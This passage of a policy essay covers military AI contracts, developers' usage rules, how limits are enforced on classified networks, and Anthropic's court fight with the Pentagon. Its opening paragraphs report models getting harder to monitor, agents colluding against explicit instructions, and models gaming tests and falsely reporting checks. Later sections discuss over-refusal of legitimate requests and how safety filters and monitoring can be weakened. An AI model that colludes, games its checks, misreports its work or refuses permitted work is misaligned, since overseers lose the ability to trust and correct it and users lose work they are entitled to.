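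Models may also be getting harder to supervise. In September, *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported concerns that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor for misaligned behaviour. If a model solves a hard problem without writing out its reasoning, a supervisor has less to read. Bengio writes that companies have released agents that collude with one another against explicit instructions.

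Models also sometimes cheat on a task, for example by gaming the test meant to check their work. This is much less serious than trying to escape human control, but a model that falsely reports having checked a list of protected buildings could still get people killed.

The evidence on biological weapons is less alarming. Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, February 2026). AI assistance made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This lends some support to Khlaaf and colleagues' complaint that policymakers concentrated too much on such weapons. However, the trial tested models from mid-2025 and people with little training, so it can't show how much a current model would help a skilled biologist.

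Loss of control has now been partly documented, while the fear that chatbots would let amateurs make weapons had not come true by mid-2025. A government that called both "speculative future risks" would miss this difference.

### What joining the two agendas would cost

Some people who worry mainly about extinction object that joining the agendas would make priorities less clear. Almost any social problem weakens a society a little, so almost any could qualify as an existential risk factor. If a fund for preventing catastrophe paid for work on all of them, it might have little left for the few measures aimed directly at the worst outcomes, such as testing whether a model shuts down when instructed to. Kasirzadeh accepts that not every social harm has existential implications, but her model doesn't yet provide a way to tell which do.

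Ethics researchers have a different reason to be wary of the shared-cause argument. A man arrested because of a faulty face match has a claim to justice whether or not his arrest makes civilisation more fragile. If his case matters only because it might contribute to a collapse, an official who thinks a collapse is unlikely can ignore him. The argument is safest when it supplements the ordinary reason to deal with present harms, which is that they hurt people.

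A shared cause also doesn't always have a shared remedy. Giving officers more time to review targets reduces the risk of both wrongful strikes and escalation. But an audit of a hiring program mostly helps job applicants, and a better way to detect a deceptive model mostly reduces future risk. Kasirzadeh herself proposes separate remedies. She wants decisive risks handled through central controls on advanced AI, similar to those on nuclear weapons, and accumulating risks handled by a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do. A government that adopted both would have to decide how much to spend on each.

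Work on present harms and work on catastrophic risks can share practical tools more easily than budgets. In November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University brought together more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists in San Francisco. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. It considers misuses ranging from misinformation to bioterrorism, as well as harm from systems that a company released too early, such as medical transcription software that invented treatments and added racial remarks to patients' records. The co-authors, who include Khlaaf and a researcher from Google DeepMind, agreed that safety depends at least as much on the whole system as on the model, which is close to what Khlaaf and Myers West say about targeting.

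François and colleagues recommend open models and tools, which let outsiders look for both present harms and catastrophic risks, but they do not argue that present harms lead to catastrophe. Openness has a drawback in military use, because an army can download a model and adapt it without the developer knowing, and the developer can't withdraw it.

Cooperation of this kind is still unusual. Roytburg and Miller found that most collaborations stay within one camp, and they classified only 609 of the 6,442 papers they studied, or 9.5%, as mixing the vocabulary of safety and ethics. They also found that chains of co-authors up to five steps long connected 16.9% of the pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher. The figure would have been somewhat higher, at 21.5%, if the labels "safety" and "ethics" had been assigned at random.

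Their most dramatic finding, a warning that contact between the fields depends on a small elite, is weaker than it looks. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains between the fields, but shuffling the labels at random still gave 52.9%. Most of this concentration therefore arises because a few researchers publish with a great many people, and it has little to do with a quarrel between safety and ethics.

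Roytburg and Miller nevertheless think the separation affects policy. They say major international reports on AI safety have largely neglected bias, while UNESCO's recommendations on AI ethics do not cover long-term catastrophic risks. Among other remedies, they propose tests that both fields would use. One would require a model to resist attempts to defeat its safeguards and also to treat different groups fairly. A developer using it would have to show whether improving one result had made the other worse.

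## What the Pentagon contracts and the companies' usage rules say

A developer could pass such a test and then agree with a customer to loosen the model's safeguards. What an army may do with a model depends on the developer's published usage policy and on a contract that the developer mostly keeps private. Since the start of 2024, OpenAI has deleted its ban on military use and Google has deleted its ban on weapons. Parts of the contracts have become public through a lawsuit, leaks and excerpts released by OpenAI, and they give a rough idea of what replaced the bans.

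### How the bans on military use ended

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm", including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The company then rewrote the page without announcing the change. The new version still prohibited customers from harming anyone, and gave developing or using weapons as an example, but it no longer mentioned the military or warfare. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported the deletion two days later.

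OpenAI's spokesman, Niko Felix, said the company had wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply. He would not say whether the new rule against harm covered all military use. He later said OpenAI wanted to pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission", such as cybersecurity tools for DARPA. That goal explains the deletion much better, since the phrase "military and warfare" was already clear.

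Khlaaf, who was then at the security firm Trail of Bits, thought the new policy emphasised legality over safety. Lucy Suchman, an emerita professor of anthropology at Lancaster University, pointed out that a ban on weapons alone would leave OpenAI free to support the command systems around them, and she called it disingenuous to separate the two. Such a ban would not cover decision-support systems. A program that ranks targets isn't a weapon in the ordinary sense, but an officer may fire a weapon because of its ranking.

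OpenAI's old ban did not cover customers who used its models through Microsoft's cloud service, which Microsoft had a licence to offer under different policies. According to TechRadar, the Pentagon had a contract with Microsoft and was already using the models in 2023.

Google's pledge ended on 4 February 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025) reported that the company had removed the passage headed "AI applications we will not pursue", which had also ruled out surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Google instead promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

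The title of Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) overstates what Google announced, but the new wording does permit such work. The old rule listed things Google would not build, so anyone could check a product against it. The new rule describes how Google makes decisions, so an outsider can't show that Google broke it without knowing how the company reviewed a project. These reviews do sometimes stop a project. In February 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, Google left a Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review.

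Anthropic kept its bans but made exceptions to them. Its *Usage Policy* allows it to "tailor use restrictions" in contracts with certain government customers. Its *Expanding access to Claude for government*, published in 2024, described exceptions for foreign intelligence analysis, for instance to combat human trafficking or identify covert influence campaigns. *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* kept the prohibitions on designing or using weapons, domestic surveillance, censorship, disinformation and malicious cyber operations. It also listed what Anthropic would consider before making an exception, including how suitable the model was for the task and how much independent and democratic oversight the agency had.

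These rules are stricter than the other developers', but they don't reliably show how the Pentagon was using Claude, Anthropic's model. In February 2026 Amodei listed operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's military uses. A reader can't tell from the public rules whether Anthropic's contracts contained wider exceptions than the published example, or whether the company did not count this work as using weapons or as malicious hacking.

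xAI had no well-known ban to remove. It launched a product line called Grok for Government as soon as the Pentagon announced its award in July 2025. As Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, recalled, an update had recently led its chatbot, Grok, to produce racist and antisemitic comments and call itself "MechaHitler". xAI later accepted an any lawful use clause, a contract term that lets the government use a model for every purpose the law allows. Albergotti (2026), in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT*, reported that both xAI and Google had agreed to this clause by February 2026 and had even removed some restrictions from their models.

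Meta's position differs because it has published models that anyone can download. Its licence for the Llama models forbade military use, but in November 2024 the company made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors.

| Developer | Earlier rule | Later rule | Known agreements with the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No "military and warfare" use | January 2024: no weapons or harm to others. February 2026: three limits on classified work | Prototypes (2025), classified networks (February and May 2026), GenAI.mil (August 2026) |
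| Google | No AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms | February 2025: "appropriate human oversight" | Prototypes (2025), GenAI.mil (December 2025), classified networks (April and May 2026) |
| Anthropic | No weapons or domestic surveillance | 2024: exceptions by contract for selected agencies | Prototypes (2025); no part in the agreements of May 2026 |
| xAI | No well-known ban | Accepted "all lawful use" | Prototypes (2025), classified networks (February and May 2026), GenAI.mil (August 2026) |
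| Meta | No military use of Llama | November 2024: exception for American national security | Not among the companies in the 2025 or May 2026 announcements |

### The prototype agreements of July 2025

The Pentagon told the public very little about its agreements with the four developers. According to Dawn, it announced OpenAI's award in June 2025, for work in "warfighting and enterprise domains". It announced the other three awards a month later. Albon noted that the Pentagon did not specify which missions the work would support.

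The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. The four companies had agreed to build prototypes for warfighting, automated decision-making, logistics and military intelligence. The prototypes became the basis of the tools that the Pentagon now runs on its classified networks. Later versions of the contracts added products, but the government withheld their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

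Each agreement caps payments at $200 million, so a company may receive less. Even if the Pentagon had spent the combined maximum of $800 million in one year, that would have been less than 0.1% of its budget of nearly a trillion dollars. Both sides may value the exchange of information more than the money.

Under all four agreements, the developers could receive datasets for testing models on military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. In return they would provide their best models, report how well these performed, predict where the technology was going, and comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy. Google would also give briefings on how adversaries use AI and lead seminars on "responsible AI". Engineers and policy experts from all four companies would join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented crisis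 and decide what each would do.

This makes the companies advisers as well as suppliers. A company that helps write the Pentagon's strategy for adopting AI has an interest in a strategy that involves buying a lot of it. Armed forces often consult their suppliers, and there is nothing wrong with asking the people who built a model what it can do. But a developer that has agreed to help shape some military decisions will find it harder to say that it leaves such decisions to elected governments.

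Khlaaf criticised the risk briefings, which the agreements describe as "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" meant to help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise". She sees a conflict of interest in companies reporting on the risks of their own products, and wants independent experts to assess those risks instead. She also questioned whether companies whose models had recently broken into other firms' networks were fit to help build safeguards.

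She is right about the incentive. A developer that forecasts an AI arms race gives its customers a reason to buy the next model, whereas one that forecast the model would misread drone images would give them a reason to wait. But developers know things about their unreleased models that no outsider does, so an assessment made without their input would be less informed. The conflict of interest is tolerable if the Pentagon treats the forecasts as one side's evidence and runs its own tests, but dangerous if it relies on the forecasts alone. The released pages don't show which it does.

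### OpenAI's amendment and its three limits

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI and the Pentagon amended their agreement to put OpenAI's models on classified networks. The amended contract allows the company's engineers to help government staff install and use the system in "warfighting support settings". These include combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American operations in a region such as the Middle East. OpenAI had mentioned engineers with security clearances in its public account, but not that they might work at these headquarters.

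The amendment also has a section titled "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely. The documents The Intercept received about Google and xAI contain no such section, but the government had not yet released those companies' contracts for classified work, which may provide for oversight.

OpenAI published some of the contract's wording, along with three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system that scores citizens. The prohibitions in the published wording are narrower than these limits. The wording permits "all lawful purposes", then prohibits the model from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The rule on high-stakes decisions has a similar condition.

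So if neither the law nor the Pentagon's policy requires human control of a particular weapon, this clause does not forbid the model to direct it. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the Pentagon that no law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons in war. The Pentagon's directive does require "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but her letter asked how it decides what is appropriate. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to pass a "five-second rule" to give the person approving an attack a few seconds to think. At five seconds each, that would still allow up to 720 approvals an hour.

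OpenAI answers that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen the limits. The published passages only partly confirm this. The sentence about testing autonomous systems cites the directive with its date, 25 January 2023, but the sentence about human control mentions "Department policy" without a date.

The limit on domestic surveillance had the same weakness. On 2 March OpenAI announced a clause under which the Pentagon shall not "intentionally" use the system for such surveillance. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept (2026) that this word was a "get out of jail free card", because the military could later say that any surveillance was unintentional. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. This limit is firmer because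 it is easier to check who uses the system than what they intended.

*OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, published in Transformer before all these details were known, argued that the protections were likely to be ineffective. "Mirage" is too strong, since OpenAI relies on technical controls as well as the contract. OpenAI also says the model will run only in the cloud, never on a device such as a drone. Amid the criticism, Altman apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and promised to renegotiate parts of it.

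Running the model only in the cloud keeps it out of a drone that has lost contact with its base, but a model in a data centre could still draw up a list of targets that another program then attacks.

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards came into question in September 2026. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) described a contract document from The Intercept's lawsuit, labelled version "P00003", in which the Pentagon sought a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate form, signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February, indicated that the company had agreed to an expanded version P00003.

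The Intercept had asked the Pentagon for final contracts only, explicitly excluding drafts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. When it asked whether the wording was in the final agreement, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had also contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told it to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to look into the matter.

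OpenAI says the document was an early draft. Its spokesman, Nate Evans, says the company rejected the wording and the Pentagon agreed to remove it before anyone signed. The Pentagon also says it released a draft by mistake.

Both sides' accounts indicate that the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refused, since Evans himself says the Pentagon proposed the wording. It is uncertain whether OpenAI ever accepted it. The signed form and the lawyer's first answer suggest that it did, but the form would also fit OpenAI's account if the two sides changed the text and kept the version number. The lawyer's reversal looks suspicious because it came after a call to the company, though a company that spotted a mistake would presumably have reported it just as fast. The complete signed contract would settle the question.

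Other evidence from the same week slightly favours OpenAI. On 9 February the company announced that it would offer ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for unclassified work. Albergotti reported that this would be the public version, with its standard guardrails, and could therefore refuse some requests. OpenAI would have had little reason to offer that version if it had just agreed to minimise refusals. But this is weak evidence, because GenAI.mil is a separate product from the classified system.

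It is also unclear how much harm the wording would have done, because "minimal refusal rates" could mean fewer mistaken refusals or fewer correct ones. Suppose analysts send a model 1,000 requests, of which the contract forbids 20. The model refuses 15 of the forbidden requests and 85 allowed ones, such as a request to summarise a report on bomb damage, so its refusal rate is 10%. Better training could eliminate the 85 mistakes and reduce the rate to 1.5%, which would make the model more useful and no less safe. To get below 1.5%, the model would have to answer requests that it now rightly refuses. A safety engineer would therefore want separate targets for the two kinds of request.

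### Google's terms and the agreements of May 2026

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks, on terms close to those OpenAI says it rejected. The Information, a technology news site, obtained details of the contract. According to eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'*, Google and the Pentagon agreed that the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons, including target selection, unless people adequately oversee and control it. But Google has no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

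*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reported that experts believed the words "should not be used" put no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, thought OpenAI's contract gave some guarantee against domestic surveillance and Google's gave none. But he cautioned that OpenAI had released only a small part of its contract, and that other parts might undermine the guarantee. Google told Axios that it remained committed to the consensus against both uses without appropriate human oversight.

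On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use" of their technology on classified networks. The War Department's announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, names SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Only some of these are known as AI developers. Nvidia is best known for chips and Amazon Web Services for cloud computing, and Reflection had not yet released a model. Anthropic was absent because it had refused to give up its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

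The agreements cover networks that the Pentagon calls Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7. Level 6 networks hold information classified up to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI on classified networks* (2026). Accounts of Level 7 differ. Breaking Defense (2026) wrote that the agreements reach the most highly classified systems, while Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, put the limit for both levels at secret. Breaking Defense is more likely to be right, since a separate level would have little purpose if it had the same limit.

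The Pentagon said the models would "augment warfighter decision-making", but it did not publish the contracts. In July Warren asked for the full text. She also asked whether all eight companies had the same terms, whether the Pentagon had offered any of them narrower language that it had denied to Anthropic, and how it checks the accuracy of AI-generated targeting information. She complained that the only evidence of success in the announcement was the number of people using AI.

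The figure of 1.3 million people in five months came from GenAI.mil, a platform that opened in December 2025 with Gemini and is meant for more than three million soldiers, civilian staff and contractors. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026. All three operate at Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified information. OpenAI's version, now called ChatGPT Mil, is for planning, policy, logistics and administration. The Pentagon describes it as "tailored to warfighter needs", which could mean that it offers ready-made help with travel forms or that it refuses fewer requests.

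Most people who use AI at the Pentagon therefore probably use it for office work, as the developers say. But the GenAI.mil figures don't show what happens on the classified networks, where mistakes are likely to matter most.

### Which limits a developer can enforce on a classified network

Classified networks are not connected to the public internet, and only people with security clearances can see what passes through them. These restrictions affect each method of enforcing a usage limit differently. Suppose a contract forbids a model from selecting targets without human control, and an officer asks it to rank 40 buildings by how likely each is to contain a command post.

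A contract term can in principle be enforced on any network. If the officer's unit attacked the buildings without checking the ranking, the company could complain or end the agreement, but only if it learned of the breach, which secrecy makes unlikely. Google would also have to show that the Pentagon had broken an obligation, which is difficult when the wording is only that something "should not" happen.

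Training a model to refuse is technically the most robust method because the training still works on an isolated network. The model can refuse a request for nerve gas without contacting its developer. The method's weakness is that the model has only the text it receives. An officer's question looks the same whether a person will spend a day checking the answer or a missile will be launched a minute later, so the text doesn't show whether the model should refuse. Further training on military data can also weaken refusals, even unintentionally.

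A filter is separate software, often a smaller model, that checks requests or answers and blocks or flags any that seem to break a rule. Developers can install filters inside a classified network, and OpenAI says it will run and update its own there. A filter can look for patterns across many requests, such as a unit asking for hundreds of rankings an hour, but somebody has to deal with what it flags.

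GenAI.mil handled tens of millions of requests in its first five months, so a hypothetical classified network might receive 4 million a month. In this example, one request in 10,000 breaks a rule, and the filter catches 90% of the violations but wrongly flags 1% of the other requests.

- Violations: 4,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 400 a month
- Violations that the filter flags: 400 × 0.9 = 360
- False alarms: 3,999,600 × 0.01 = about 40,000

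Fewer than one flag in 100 would be a real violation. If each reviewer checked 100 flags a day, 20 days a month, the job would take about 20 people with clearances. A large developer could afford that. But a government that can have the filters adjusted, as Google's contract allows, could eliminate most of the flags.

Cleared staff can understand situations that a filter can't. For example, an engineer at a combatant command might notice that officers approve every ranking within seconds. But the engineer is there to help those officers use the system, and sees only what they choose to share. An engineer who finds a problem can tell colleagues with the right clearance but not the public, and perhaps can't give the details to the executives who would decide whether to end the contract.

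An audit compares a record of what people asked the model with what the contract allows. The network can keep such a record as easily as any other network can, so secrecy limits who can carry out an audit but doesn't prevent one. A researcher at Google DeepMind told Nolan that staff feared uses of their work that they "cannot see or verify". OpenAI says its arrangement lets it "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects the limits. To do so, it would need access to the records and enough people with security clearances to read them. The terms of that access, if the two sides agreed on any, are probably in the oversight section that the government blacked out.

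## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over two limits

Anthropic could check even less than OpenAI says it can. On the Pentagon's systems, it could not see what officers asked Claude or block the answers, so its usage limits existed only as contract terms. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop the last two limits. Anthropic refused, and the government declared the company a risk to national security.

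The dispute is the clearest test so far of whether a developer will keep to its stated limits under pressure from a very large customer. It is also unusually well documented, because Anthropic sued in two courts and the government had to produce its emails and memos. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts.

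### The two limits and what Anthropic allowed

Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Both limits were narrow, since the first did not protect foreigners and the second let the Pentagon use Claude in decision-support systems, where a person approves each target. By January 2026 the policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. Anthropic's government terms therefore contained wider exceptions than the example it had published in 2024, which still prohibited malicious cyber operations.

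Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. It did not believe Claude could carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, it argued that legislators had not written existing law with AI in mind, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. A more reliable model would remove the first objection, and a better law might remove the second. But Anthropic also told the court that dropping limits it considered essential would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", which makes the limits sound much less negotiable.

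Lin called the policy "a purely contractual limit". Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, includes software that scores each request for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the software can't intervene. The company also can't access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. If an officer had used Claude to direct an autonomous drone, Anthropic would probably have found out only if somebody told it.

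### From negotiation to punishment

By the time of the dispute, the Pentagon relied heavily on Claude. Defence and intelligence agencies had used it since 2024. After 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency had cleared Anthropic to support top secret work, with the two limits already in place. In the autumn of 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two.

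In a memo on 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. That section of the memo was headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, kept exchanging draft clauses by email. Amodei wrote that his proposals reflected how the models behaved and failed, and were not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

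Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, met Hegseth and other Pentagon officials on 24 February. Hegseth told them that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold "any veto power" over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it did not, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security, which excludes its products. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. It is hard to reconcile the threat to exclude Claude as a security risk with the threat to compel its supply as essential to national defence.

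Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, just over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it, even on work unrelated to defence.

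Michael wrote a four-page memo to justify the designation afterwards, on 2 March, and Hegseth signed it the next day. Anthropic received the notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March, by Lin's account, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days.

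### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws that let the government exclude a risky supplier. Officials had rarely used either law. Before the rulings, Lawfare, a legal publication, found only one publicly reported case. Anthropic had to challenge the use of each law in a different court.

| | Older procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Supply chain law of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
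| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
| What Anthropic challenged | The designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | The Pentagon's exclusion of Claude |
| Interim ruling | 26 March: Lin blocked all three measures | 8 April: the court let the exclusion continue |
| Main ruling | 27 August: the measures were unlawful | 25 September: the exclusion was lawful, by two votes to one |

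Lin decided that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the measures, and the government then had to show that it would have taken them without that motive. On motive, Lin relied mostly on officials' words. Hegseth had complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael, in his memo, gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason its risk level had risen.

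The government replied that it would have reached the same view if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin did not believe this. The Pentagon had accepted the two limits for two years, during which it praised Claude and gave Anthropic a security clearance. The record contains no mention of a supply chain risk from before the dispute became public.

She also found the technical case for the designation very weak. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but the government later dropped that claim. It argued instead that AI models are so opaque that Anthropic could hide a harmful change in a future version. This is a reasonable worry about any developer's model. But the Pentagon tests each new version of Claude and decides whether to install it, and it offered no evidence that those tests would miss sabotage.

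The older law defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system. Lin read this as covering covert acts, "not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". Hegseth had also skipped several safeguards. He asserted, without explaining why, that no milder measure would work. The Pentagon's regulations required a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but Hegseth used one from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Anthropic had no chance to answer the accusations beforehand.

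The government's continued dealings with Anthropic are the best evidence that it did not fear sabotage. Two days after calling the company an unacceptable threat, Michael thought a contract was close. In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news reports cited by Lin indicated that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy the model.

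Lin's ruling protects a supplier from being punished for criticising the government, but it does not require the Pentagon to accept the two limits. She wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

### Why the D.C. Circuit disagreed

A month later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the central holding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude's continued use as a security risk covered by the law.

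The decision depended on how the judges read the 2018 law. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains their reasoning; CCIA is a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court. The law's list of dangers begins with sabotage and ends with "otherwise manipulate", and Anthropic argued that the whole list implied ill intent. The majority answered that "manipulate" can simply mean to control skilfully, and "deny" can mean to decline to allow a use. On that reading, the law is concerned with "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", so a supplier can be a risk even if it states its terms openly and means well.

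Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Katsas also worried about the battlefield, citing the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Models do sometimes refuse legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem. A refusal during an air defence operation would be far worse. However, such refusals come from training, and the dispute was over contract clauses, which can't switch off a model. The Pentagon could deal with unwanted refusals by testing for them before installing the model.

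The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. As the headline of Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) indicates, the majority attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, not to its speech. There is a good argument for this view, since Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished this way, and the government acted only after he refused the clause. Lin answered that the limits were just as old. The change in February was that Anthropic refused publicly. That refusal was both a contract decision and political speech, so it's hard to say which provoked the government.

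Henderson used the same methods of interpretation as the majority but reached the opposite conclusion. She thought Congress was targeting "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is "willing and able to enforce" restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable.

If she is right about the effect, the law now discourages the limits most worth having, because a developer that can enforce its rules is more exposed than one that can't. OpenAI runs its models on its own cloud and updates its own filters, so it is probably better placed to interrupt the Pentagon's work than Anthropic was. The Pentagon signed with OpenAI anyway, so it evidently cared less about whether a supplier could interfere than about whether it had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

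The two courts applied different laws, and "manipulate" is broader than "subvert". The courts also differed in how much they trusted the government. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit in April weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a war. Lin wrote that national security was not "a blank check" for retaliation.

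Neither difference fully explains the disagreement about speech, since the same First Amendment applies in both courts. But the rulings overlap less than they seem to, because Lin was also judging Trump's ban on all federal use and Hegseth's order to contractors, which the government conceded no statute authorised. Someone could therefore accept that the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own systems and still think the ban and the order unlawful.

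### The petition for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked for either the same three D.C. Circuit judges or the full court to reconsider the ruling. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's complaint that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had denied it the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required.

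In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported Anthropic's petition.

The court had still not decided on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and the exclusion stands until the court acts.

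### Whether the refusal changed military practice

The Pentagon replaced Claude fairly quickly. OpenAI signed its agreement for classified work on the day of Anthropic's deadline, and eight companies had signed by May. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that the move away from Anthropic on classified systems was about 90% complete and would be finished by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). That was a little late, since the Pentagon's own 180-day deadline had passed at the start of September. The Pentagon had moved the work on Project Maven months earlier.

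Michael added that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster. He wrote the memo against Anthropic, so he is not a neutral judge. Even if the new models are worse, the Pentagon now uses them for the work that Claude did.

So the refusal did not reduce the military's use of foundation models, and no public evidence shows whether it prevented either of the two uses Anthropic had forbidden. The replacement terms are looser on paper, because OpenAI's contract only conditionally forbids its model to direct autonomous weapons, while Anthropic's policy prohibited lethal autonomous warfare outright. Hegseth had ruled out any contract that kept Anthropic's limits, so they would have disappeared even if Anthropic had given in.

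The dispute may have helped indirectly. Within days, OpenAI added language on domestic surveillance to its own agreement amid public criticism, which Anthropic's stand had probably intensified. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, though both companies went on to work with the Pentagon on classified networks.

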